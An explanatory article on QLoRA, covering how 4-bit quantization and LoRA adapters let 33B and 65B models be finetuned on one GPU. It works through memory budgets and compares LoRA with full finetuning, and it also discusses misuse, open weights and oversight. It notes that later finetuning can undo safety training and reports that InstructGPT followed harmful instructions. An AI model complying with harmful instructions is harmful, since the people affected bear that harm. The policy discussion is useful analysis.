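# Finetuning large AI models on a single GPU: effects on access, misuse and oversight

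## What is finetuning, and why did its cost matter?

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of examples, to change how the model behaves or what it can do. Companies use it to turn raw language models into chatbots, and a hospital might use it to adapt a general model to X-ray images. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, but in early 2023, finetuning the largest models in circulation still took more computer memory than a small team was likely to own. In May of that year, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a University of Washington group, reported finetuning a model with 65 billion parameters on one graphics card. The method cut the memory needed from more than 780 gigabytes (GB) to less than 48. Anyone with a copy of a model can use the method to change it however they want, so its effects on misuse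 and oversight matter as much as its effects on research.

### Parameters, pretraining and finetuning

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and "65B" after a model's name means that it has about 65 billion of them. Training sets their values. Once training ends, the model is essentially a very large file of these numbers, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model or train it further.

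Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The network receives some text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This repeats over an enormous body of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta pretrained a model with 65 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The run used 2,048 high-end processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

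A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it may not answer a question. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's raw model of the time, might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. It continues the request as if it were text on a random web page, where one essay topic may well follow another. InstructGPT, a finetuned version of the same model, replied: "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

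*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers, and finetuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team finetuned the first model further to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. Human judges preferred the outputs of a finetuned model with 1.3B parameters to those of the raw GPT-3 with 175B.

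Finetuning GPT-3 took far less computation than pretraining it. Pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, while the two rounds of finetuning at the same model size used 4.9 and 60. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described finetuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because such a small run can teach a model only a limited amount that is new. Anyone who finetunes a model therefore starts with nearly all of the computation already done. The starting model is called the base model, and the finetuned model is called a derivative.

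InstructGPT followed instructions well, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues described this willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation, and OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem. Developers have since dealt with it mostly through safety training, which is further finetuning with examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests. Safety training changes the same weights as any other finetuning, so a later finetuning run can change them again.

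### Why GPU memory sets the limit

These processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same. A GPU works fastest on data in its own memory, which is on the card and cannot be enlarged by the owner. A slow GPU only makes training take longer, but if the model does not fit in memory, an ordinary training run stops with an error. Software can move parts of the model to and from the computer's main memory, but this slows training, so the usual remedy has been to spread the model over several GPUs.

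Three sizes of GPU memory matter for the events of 2023. The largest consumer cards, sold mostly for games, had 24 GB. Professional workstation cards had 48 GB. Data centres used Nvidia's A100, which had up to 80 GB and was usually installed eight to a server.

At the standard precision of 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes, so a 65B model takes up 130 GB. Training needs much more memory, because the GPU also has to store, for every weight it may change, the correction being calculated and a record of earlier corrections. Dettmers and colleagues give a figure of 780 GB for full finetuning of the 65B model, which updates every weight. That is 12 bytes per weight. The last column below applies that rate to the other LLaMA sizes as a rough guide, since actual needs vary with the software and the length of the training texts.

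| Model size | Weights alone, at 16 bits | Smallest of the three cards that holds them | Full finetuning, at 12 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 24 GB consumer card | 84 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 48 GB professional card | 156 GB |
| 33B | 66 GB | 80 GB data-centre card | 396 GB |
| 65B | 130 GB | none | 780 GB |

Finetuning a model thus took far more memory than running it. Touvron and colleagues stressed that their 13B model, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, could run on a single GPU. By the arithmetic above, full finetuning of even the 7B model would need slightly more memory than an A100, the largest of the three cards, provides. The 65B model would have needed at least ten A100s, 17 professional cards or 33 consumer cards.

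### Downloadable weights and company interfaces

To finetune a model on their own GPU, a person needs its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Some companies also offer hosted finetuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the company runs the training on its own machines.

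A company that offers its model through an API can control how people use it. Ouyang and colleagues noted that it can limit what customers use the model for, monitor for misuse, cap the volume of requests and cut off people who break the rules. These measures and the model's safety training together make up its safeguards. Ouyang and colleagues also named two drawbacks, which are less transparency and more power for the company that sets the limits. They added that keeping models inside the few organisations able to train them would shut most people out of the technology.

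The person running an open-weight model decides whether to use any outer layer of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. It also points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

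### The position in spring 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA, in four sizes from 7B to 65B, to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use. Early in March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then open to the public. Meta stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought this outcome was worse than either full openness or real restriction, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but any malicious person who looked for it could find it. CyberScoop judged that people could readily use LLaMA to produce spam or disinformation, but that finetuning it for harmful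 tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill.

Researchers soon showed that finetuning required little money, at least for the smaller versions. In mid-March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University turned the 7B LLaMA into a chatbot called *Alpaca*. They started with 175 examples written by people and used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then finetuned LLaMA on the generated examples for three hours on eight A100s, which cost under $100. The finetuning took 24 GPU-hours, compared with about 82,000 for pretraining the same model. When the five student authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model won 89. It was a small test judged by the system's own makers, as they acknowledged.

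Alpaca's developers wrote that it had no adequate safety measures and was not ready for general use. They later took down the public demonstration, partly because of hosting costs and partly because their content filters were not good enough. They still published the training recipe and data. They reasoned that the recipe would show bad actors what was feasible but would also alert people working on defences, and that once such a simple recipe was public, the data and code added little further risk.

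Later that month, LMSYS, a group from American and Emirati universities, released *Vicuna* (2023), a 13B-parameter chatbot finetuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training took one day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300. The group reported that Vicuna achieved 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on another model, GPT-4, grading answers to 80 questions. The group called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

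The 33B and 65B versions were harder to finetune. According to Dettmers and colleagues, a single server of high-memory GPUs could fully finetune models only up to about 11B. Judging by Vicuna, careful engineering could raise that limit a little, but not to 65B, which needed at least two eight-GPU servers. Dettmers and colleagues described finetuning at that scale as "prohibitively expensive".

Finetuning a model with ten times the parameters takes roughly ten times the computation, so at the prices the Stanford team paid, an Alpaca-style run on the 65B model might have cost about a thousand dollars in rented server time. This rough estimate leaves out failed attempts and the expertise needed to make two servers work as one. A funded laboratory could have managed it, but a student or hobbyist with a single card could not. People who rent servers also deal with a company that knows who is paying.

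### What the QLoRA authors expected

QLoRA stores the base model at 4 bits per weight, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a small set of added weights. Dettmers and colleagues presented it as the first method to finetune a 33B model on one consumer GPU and a 65B model on one professional GPU with no loss of quality compared with full finetuning. To demonstrate it, they trained a family of chatbots called Guanaco from LLaMA, the 33B version in under 12 hours and the 65B version in 24. They also released their code and built the method into the Hugging Face software library, which many developers already used. The Decoder's *Guanaco is a ChatGPT competitor trained on a single GPU* quoted a user who reported within days that they had finetuned a 33B model in a few hours on Google Colab, a service that rents out GPUs through a web browser.

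The paper ends with a short, mostly hopeful statement of broader impacts. Since finetuning turns a raw model into a chatbot, the authors expected their method to make finetuning common, especially among the researchers with the fewest resources. They called QLoRA an "equalizing factor" that would help close the gap between large corporations and small teams with consumer GPUs. They also hoped it would improve privacy, because people could keep their data and models to themselves. They estimated that a phone could finetune a small model on three million tokens while charging overnight.

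"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" acknowledges the risk of misuse in a single sentence, calling finetuning a "dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm". It does not discuss who might abuse it or how. It argues that wide access would allow better independent analysis than leaving language models to corporations that release neither models nor code for auditing, and it concludes that the overall effect would be "broadly positive".

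QLoRA let more people adapt a large model once someone else had paid to pretrain it and the weights were available, either by the developer's choice or, as with LLaMA, partly without the developer's consent. It did not make pretraining cheaper, and because it needs the weights, it does not open closed models to outside inspection.

Later that year Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, were more pessimistic about the same trend, and cited QLoRA as one example of it. They argued that cheaper finetuning would make it easier for small groups to cause harm, even after allowing for the help it gave defenders. They conceded that the models of the day did not seem useful for a chemical attack, their main illustration, so the argument applied mainly to later models. They also expected people to pool hardware and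 combine one another's finetuned models. This would produce more systems in need of safety testing, some from anonymous developers who would be hard to charge for it. They saw benefits as well, including safety research in poorly funded laboratories and models for minority languages.

The two papers disagree more about what would follow from the facts of 2023 than about the facts themselves. On access, the question is whether cheap finetuning gave people who had been shut out the use of capable models, and which models. On misuse, it is whether finetuning gives people who intend harm anything they could not already get. On oversight, it is who can still check or correct a model's behaviour once anyone with a graphics card can change it at home.

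## How does a 65-billion-parameter model fit on one GPU?

QLoRA saves memory in two ways. It trains about 1% as many parameters as full finetuning, and it compresses the model's original weights, which it doesn't train, to about a quarter of their usual size. Training fewer parameters, a 2021 technique called LoRA, cuts the memory needed to finetune a 65B model from 780 GB to about 140 GB. Compression then cuts it to about 45 GB, which fits on a 48 GB GPU.

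### What full finetuning keeps in memory

Finetuning uses the same cycle of predicting and adjusting as pretraining. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions and the software scores how wrong they are. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A program called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

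Gradients from a single batch of text are noisy, so the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps records. For each weight it stores a running average of past gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, r. Leaving out some minor terms, the update is:

new weight = old weight − α × m / √r

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves by about α each time, while one whose gradients keep changing direction hardly moves. The records take 8 bytes of memory per weight, according to *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), because each of the two averages is a 32-bit number. The weight and its gradient add 16 bits (2 bytes) each, which brings the total to 12 bytes per weight, or 780 GB for 65 billion weights.

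| Item | Bytes per weight | For 65 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 130 GB |
| Gradient | 2 | 130 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 520 GB |
| Total | 12 | 780 GB |

If anything, this total is low. Many engineers also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, because a very small update can vanish when added to a 16-bit number. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, therefore counts 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. At that rate, a 65B model needs 1,040 GB. Neither total includes the memory for the text being processed.

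Adam's averages make up two thirds of the 780 GB. The 2021 paper on 8-bit optimizers showed how to store them in 2 bytes per weight instead of 8. That would bring full finetuning of a 65B model down to 390 GB, which still requires five of the largest data-centre cards. Weights and gradients alone take up 260 GB of that. Reducing memory much further requires leaving most of the weights unchanged, so that the software doesn't have to store gradients and averages for them.

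### LoRA: training a small addition to each matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. The 65B LLaMA represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers throughout its 80 layers, according to Touvron and colleagues. A layer multiplies this list, X, by a weight matrix, W, to produce an output, Y. Full finetuning replaces W with a changed matrix of the same size.

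Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and training a small addition to it. They hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task is simple in a specific mathematical sense: it has a low rank. A matrix of rank r is the product of a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and a short, wide one with r rows. If r is small, the two narrow matrices contain far fewer numbers than the full one. In the notation of the QLoRA paper, the layer becomes:

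Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

W is frozen, meaning training never changes it. L₁ and L₂ are the two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, and s is a fixed number that scales their effect.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W has about 67 million entries. At rank 64, which Dettmers and colleagues used for their chatbots, L₁ is 8,192 by 64 and L₂ is 64 by 8,192. Together they have about 1.05 million entries, 64 times fewer than W. Their product, L₁L₂, is the same size as W and can alter every entry of it, but only in patterns that 1.05 million numbers can express. The computer never has to build this product. It multiplies X by L₁ first, which shrinks each token's 8,192 numbers to 64, and then by L₂, which expands them back to 8,192.

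Hu and colleagues start one of the two matrices at random values and the other at zero. The product of the matrices is then zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model at the start of training.

Earlier researchers tested adapters mainly on the matrices in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the text. Dettmers and colleagues found that adapters on only some of the attention matrices did not match full finetuning on large models, so they put adapters on every large matrix in every layer. The 65B LLaMA has seven such matrices in each of its 80 layers, and their adapters contain about 0.8 billion trained numbers, or 1.2% of the model's size. At 12 bytes each, these numbers need 9.6 GB of memory.

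The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer records, but they still have to be in memory because the model cannot process text without them. At 16 bits they take up 130 GB. Hu and colleagues met the same limit with GPT-3. LoRA cut the memory for training it from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, which is the size of its 175 billion weights at two bytes each. For the 65B LLaMA, LoRA alone would need about 140 GB, or two large data-centre cards instead of ten. That would save a laboratory a lot of hardware, but the model still wouldn't fit on a single card.

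Finetuning with LoRA also produces only a small file. When Hu and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 with rank-4 adapters on two types of matrix, they needed to save only 35 MB instead of 350 GB. Anyone who already has the base model can load the file on top of it, swap it for another, or add the product L₁L₂ to W permanently so that the finetuned model runs as fast as the original.

### Quantization in blocks

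To get below 130 GB, QLoRA has to store each frozen weight in fewer bits. This is quantization. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The software therefore picks 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1 and replaces each weight with the number of the nearest level. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out the procedure for a group of weights:

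1. Find the largest absolute value in the group, M.
2. Divide every weight by M, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.
3. For each result, find the nearest of the 16 levels and store its 4-bit number.
4. Store M as well. To restore a weight, look up its level and multiply by M.

M is called the quantization constant. A single very large weight, an outlier, makes M large for the whole group, so the other weights are scaled close to zero and share only a few levels. The 2021 paper gives the example of a million normally distributed values that include an outlier of 5. Less than 1% of the values lie above 3, so the levels between 3 and 5 are almost unused.

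Splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own constant, limits an outlier's effect to its own block. QLoRA uses blocks of 64 weights. Smaller blocks improve precision but need more constants, which also take up memory.

QLoRA adds three techniques: a set of quantization levels designed for neural networks, a way to shrink the quantization constants, and a way to handle brief memory shortages. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which adapts a language model to describe what proteins do, still uses all three.

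### The NormalFloat levels

Evenly spaced levels would waste precision, because a trained network's weights are not evenly spread. Most are close to zero and few are large, roughly following the bell curve of a normal distribution. Dettmers and colleagues ran a statistical test for this pattern on each neuron's weights in the 7B LLaMA. About 7.5% of neurons failed, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the pattern holds with a few exceptions.

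Their 4-bit NormalFloat type, or NF4, has more levels where there are more weights. The idea is to divide the bell curve into slices of equal probability, so that each level represents about the same number of weights. Rounded to three decimals, the levels are:

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The gaps near zero are about 0.08 to 0.09, and the outermost gaps are about 0.3.

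Yoshida describes how the QLoRA code calculates the levels. For the positive half, it takes nine evenly spaced probabilities from 0.5 to about 0.968. For each one, it finds the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It then divides all the points by the largest, 1.848, so that the top level is exactly 1. For instance, the first probability above 0.5 is about 0.558. Its point on the curve is 0.147, which divided by 1.848 gives 0.080, the first level above zero.

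The negative half uses eight probabilities instead of nine. Both halves include zero, so removing the duplicate leaves 16 levels. The halves are deliberately uneven because 16 symmetric levels would not include zero. Dettmers and colleagues wanted an exact zero so that zero entries, such as the padding that fills out short texts, are restored without error.

NF4 does not use all its levels equally often, although Dettmers and colleagues call it "information theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights on the grounds that it does. Yoshida showed that dividing each block by its own largest value changes the distribution, and that the change depends on the block size. In the 13B LLaMA, the share of weights at each level ranged from about 2% to 9%, when equal use would mean 6.25%. Yoshida then built sets of levels that were used equally, and they worked worse than NF4. Another set,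 designed to minimise the average rounding error, did about as well as NF4 at QLoRA's block size and tended to do better only with much larger blocks. The theory behind NF4 is therefore less exact than the QLoRA paper suggests, but Yoshida stressed that this does not affect the paper's measured results, in which models stored in NF4 predicted text better than models stored in 4-bit integers or ordinary 4-bit floating-point numbers.

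### One weight, compressed and restored

Suppose that a weight is 0.0300 and that the largest absolute value in its block of 64 is 0.0800.

- Dividing 0.0300 by 0.0800 gives 0.375.
- The nearest levels are 0.338 and 0.441. The value 0.375 is closer to 0.338, which is level 11 if the count starts from 0.
- The software stores 11, which is 1011 in binary. These four bits replace the original sixteen.
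- To restore the weight, the software looks up level 11 and multiplies 0.338 by 0.0800, which gives 0.0270.

The restored weight is 10% too small. Other weights in the block come back too large or almost exact. The largest weight comes back exactly, as 0.0800, because it scales to 1, which is one of the levels. Positive weights below about 4% of the largest value become zero.

If the block had also contained an outlier of 0.8, the same weight would have scaled to 0.0375 and rounded to zero. With blocks of 64 weights, an outlier can affect at most 63 others in this way.

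### Double quantization

Each block of 64 weights has a constant, normally stored as a 32-bit number. This adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" storage takes 4.5 bits per weight. For a 65-billion-parameter model, the constants take up about 4 GB.

Double quantization compresses the constants in the same way as the weights. The software collects them in groups of 256, subtracts their average (they are all positive, and the levels work best for values centred on zero), and stores each one in 8 bits. Each group needs one 32-bit constant of its own. The overhead per weight is now:

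8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits

Storing the quantization constants in eight bits saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 GB for a 65B model. Dettmers and colleagues saw no loss of performance from this. In total, quantization reduces the size of the 65B model's weights from 130 GB to 33.6 GB.

### How training works when most weights are frozen

Compressing a model to run it was already common in 2023. Training a compressed model was harder, because training depends on very small changes to the weights. Dettmers and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for their largest models, so Adam changes each weight by roughly that much in one step. In the block above, the gap between levels 11 and 12 is 0.0082, about eighty times as large. If the software tried to train the 4-bit weights directly, rounding would erase almost every update.

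QLoRA avoids this problem by never updating the 4-bit weights. Only the adapters change, and they are 16-bit numbers that can register small steps. For each matrix, the forward pass works like this:

1. The GPU restores the constants from 8 bits, and then uses them to restore the block's weights from 4 bits to 16.
2. It multiplies X by the restored matrix.
3. It multiplies X by L₁ and then by L₂, and adds the result.
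4. It discards the restored matrix and keeps only the 4-bit version.

The GPU restores weights to 16 bits only when a calculation uses them, so it never holds the whole model at that precision. A restored matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights temporarily takes up only 134 MB on a 48 GB card.

The backward pass needs the frozen weights as well. An adapter in layer 10 affects the final answer only through layers 11 to 80, so to find out how it should change, the software has to trace the error back through all of them. Let G stand for the gradient of the error with respect to a layer's output Y, and W̃ for the restored weights. The superscript T means that rows and columns swap places. The layer then needs three results:

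- the gradient for L₁, which is sXᵀGL₂ᵀ
- the gradient for L₂, which is s(XL₁)ᵀG
- the gradient to pass back to the layer before, which is GW̃ᵀ + sGL₂ᵀL₁ᵀ

The third expression multiplies by W̃ as a set of fixed numbers, so the GPU restores the matrix once more, uses it and discards it. None of the three expressions requires computing how the error would change if W changed. That would take a gradient for every frozen weight, which is what made full finetuning need so much memory, and it would also run into the rounding problem.

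The adapters learn on top of the restored weights, which still contain rounding errors from compression. Training can therefore correct some of the damage from compression while it teaches the model the new task. The next section examines how much of the lost quality it recovers.

QLoRA stores weights in 4 bits but still does the multiplications at 16 or 32 bits, as Hugging Face's *Making LLMs even more accessible with bitsandbytes, 4-bit quantization and QLoRA* explains. LoRA saves some computation because it doesn't calculate gradients for frozen weights, and Hu and colleagues measured a 25% gain in training speed on GPT-3. But QLoRA loses some time by repeatedly restoring the weights to higher precision.

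### Paged optimizers and memory spikes

Memory use varies during training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer, and these grow with the length of the text. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique, keeps only a few of these results and recalculates the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. Dettmers and colleagues report that for the 7B LLaMA, processing one text at a time, it reduced the gradients of the layers' inputs from 567 MB to an average of 18 MB. But the recalculation causes short spikes in memory use, and a spike on an unusually long text can end a run with an error after many hours.

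Paged optimizers handle these spikes with a feature of Nvidia's GPUs that automatically moves data between the card and the computer's main memory, much as computers move data to disk when main memory is full. QLoRA applies this feature to Adam's averages, which the GPU needs only at the end of each step, when it updates the adapters. If the GPU runs out of memory during the forward or backward pass, the averages move to main memory and return in time for the update.

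Dettmers and colleagues give few measurements of paged optimizers, and note that paging happens only with long texts, which are rare. They found that a 65B model on a 48 GB card trained as fast with paged optimizers as with regular ones, at 16 texts per batch. They did not determine when paging slows training down.

### The budget for each card

Dettmers and colleagues report that the finished 33B chatbot takes 21 GB of memory and the 65B chatbot takes 41 GB. That leaves 3 GB free on a 24 GB consumer card and 7 GB on a 48 GB professional card. Training also needs memory for gradients, the Adam optimizer's averages and intermediate results. They give training totals of 24.7 GB for the 33B model and 45.0 GB for the 65B model, using gradient checkpointing and one 512-token text at a time.

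The table below breaks down those totals using the arithmetic in this section and the exact model sizes of 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights. The last item before the total is the amount left after subtracting the other items from the total.

| | 33B model | 65B model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, at 4.127 bits each | 16.8 GB | 33.6 GB |
| Adapters with their gradients and averages, at 12 bytes per trained number | 5.8 GB | 9.6 GB |
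| Everything else | 2.1 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Training total | 24.7 GB | 45.0 GB |
| Memory on the card | 24 GB | 48 GB |

"Everything else" includes intermediate results and the parts of the network that the software leaves at 16 bits. The finished chatbots' figures of 21 GB and 41 GB are higher than those in the first row, presumably because running a chatbot also takes memory for its adapters, those 16-bit parts and some working space.

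The 65B model fits with 3 GB to spare, which is almost exactly what double quantization saves. A 33B model can be finetuned on one consumer GPU, as claimed, but not within the GPU's memory alone. It is 0.7 GB too large for the card and trains there only because paged optimizers can move some of the 3.9 GB of Adam's averages to the computer's main memory.

Both budgets assume short texts. In PyTorch's *Finetune LLMs on your own consumer hardware*, a 7B model should have needed about 4.5 GB, but it used 7 GB with texts of 512 tokens and 10 GB with texts of 1,024. In similar tests by Hugging Face on a 16 GB card, a 7B model ran out of memory at 1,024 tokens without gradient checkpointing, but not with it. A 13B model with checkpointing also ran out at 1,024 tokens until the testers added double quantization, which saves only about 0.6 GB at that size.

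## Does cheap finetuning work as well as the expensive kind?

LoRA works nearly as well as full finetuning for turning a base model into a chatbot or teaching it one narrow task from a few thousand examples. It does worse when the model must learn a large amount of new material, such as billions of tokens of code. The QLoRA paper tested only part of this, and researchers worked out most of the rest over the next three years.

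### What the QLoRA paper compared

QLoRA could do worse than full finetuning because it compresses the base model to 4 bits and trains only the adapters. Dettmers and colleagues tested both effects together on models of up to 3B parameters and found that QLoRA matched full finetuning. For the largest LLaMA models, full finetuning was too expensive, so they compared QLoRA with LoRA on a 16-bit base model, which measures only the harm from compression.

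"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports results for all four sizes of LLaMA, finetuned separately on two sets of instructions and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. The 16-bit models averaged 53.0%, the 4-bit NormalFloat models 53.1%, and models stored in an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format 52.2%. Some individual pairs differed more than the 16-bit and NormalFloat averages did. On one dataset, the NormalFloat version scored 1.3 points lower at 33B and 1.4 points higher at 65B. Since the differences run in both directions, they look like noise, and compression to NormalFloat seems to have barely affected scores on this exam.

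For models with 33B and 65B parameters, the claim that QLoRA performs as well as full finetuning therefore depends on the assumption that LoRA does too. The QLoRA paper acknowledges that it did not show this, because of the expense.

### How good was Guanaco?

The team trained Guanaco on about 9,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection. They tested the chatbots on the same 80 questions that Vicuna's developers used and had GPT-4 score each answer alongside ChatGPT's. Guanaco 65B scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total, and the 33B version scored 97.8%.

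The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.4 points, which overlaps heavily with the interval for Vicuna, a 13B model that scored 94.9%. GPT-4's grading also depended on the order of the two answers. Guanaco 65B got 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other.

Human raters who judged answers to the same 80 questions preferred Guanaco 65B to ChatGPT. But they ranked the 7B Guanaco third of eight systems, just above the 33B version, while GPT-4 ranked the 7B version last. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 put ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco 65B. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that current chatbot benchmarks were "not trustworthy" as measures of how good a chatbot is.

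Guanaco's exam results were weaker. The 65B version scored 62.2% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the LLaMA model it started from. The 13B and 33B versions also scored slightly lower than their base models, and only the 7B version improved. Finetuning on another dataset, FLAN v2, raised the 65B LLaMA model's MMLU score to 63.9% but produced a poor chatbot, with 48.4% of ChatGPT's score. FLAN v2 had 50 times as many examples as Guanaco's training set, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number.

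### The imitation objection

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, argued that chatbots like Alpaca and Vicuna had copied ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. They finetuned models of 1.5B to 13B on up to 150 million tokens of conversation, mostly from ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team then tried a test of factual questions, with these results:

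| Model | Correct answers, 7B | Correct answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before finetuning | 17% | 20% |
| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After 6,000 examples of similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation had made the models less accurate. A larger base model helped, but more of the same data did not. The crowdworkers missed the drop in accuracy because the answers were fluent and confident. In one example, the finetuned model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

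This objection is about what a modest dataset can teach, so it applies to full finetuning as much as to QLoRA. It applies only partly to Guanaco, which did not learn from ChatGPT's answers because Open Assistant's rules barred contributors from using GPT models. But Guanaco's results have the same pattern of high ratings and flat exam scores, and its makers relied on the kind of grading that Gudibande and colleagues had found easy to fool. The last row of the table also limits the objection, since a few thousand well-chosen examples improved a specific ability and closed more than half of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT.

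### LoRA against full finetuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared the two methods on harder material. They trained the 7B version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, on code and on mathematics, using either raw text or sets of questions and answers. The table gives the highest share of test problems each method solved. Rank 256 is four times the rank used for Guanaco.

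| Training material | Full finetuning | LoRA at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematical text, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 64.2% | 63.4% |

When trained on raw text, LoRA never matched full finetuning. On code questions, it did so only at the high rank. After four passes through the data, the lower-rank adapters fell short, with rank 16 solving 35.8% of the problems and rank 64 solving 41.7%. On a general mixture of chat data, even low ranks matched full finetuning in conversation quality.

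A higher rank needs more memory, which limits this remedy on a single card. A rank-256 adapter for the 65B LLaMA would have about 3.2 billion trained parameters. At 12 bytes each, they would need 38 GB on top of the 34 GB for the compressed model, too much for a 48 GB card. For a 7B model, the same rank fits easily on a consumer card.

LoRA models kept more of their earlier abilities than fully finetuned ones. After training on code questions, the fully finetuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, which counts against the explanation that it forgets less simply because it learns less. This advantage disappeared at high learning rates.

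In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* proposed that LoRA falls short when the training data contains more information than the adapter can store. Earlier research had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains roughly 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on an 8B model has 0.7 billion parameters, enough to store about 1.4 billion bits, and 20 billion tokens of code could contain more than ten times that. Guanaco's 9,000 training conversations, even at 1,000 tokens each, would contain only about 9 million bits, while the 65B model's adapters could store about 1.6 billion.

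These are rough upper limits, because a model can learn from its training text without memorising it. They also don't explain all of Biderman and colleagues' results. Their rank-64 adapter could hold about 300 million bits, four times what the code questions contained, but it still fell well short of full finetuning.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full finetuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both will put one at a disadvantage. On small and medium instruction datasets, the two methods performed equally well, provided that LoRA's adapters covered all the layers, as in QLoRA. LoRA performed worse than full finetuning when each update used a large batch of examples. It needed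 about two thirds as much computation per training step.

The largest recent comparison found that full finetuning had a small but consistent advantage over LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models from 0.6B to 32B at Baseten, an AI company, using 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Fully finetuned models predicted unseen examples at least as well as those trained with LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full finetuning, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The two methods were still close at 235B. These results provide much of the evidence that Dettmers and colleagues lacked at 33B and above, although for LoRA rather than QLoRA.

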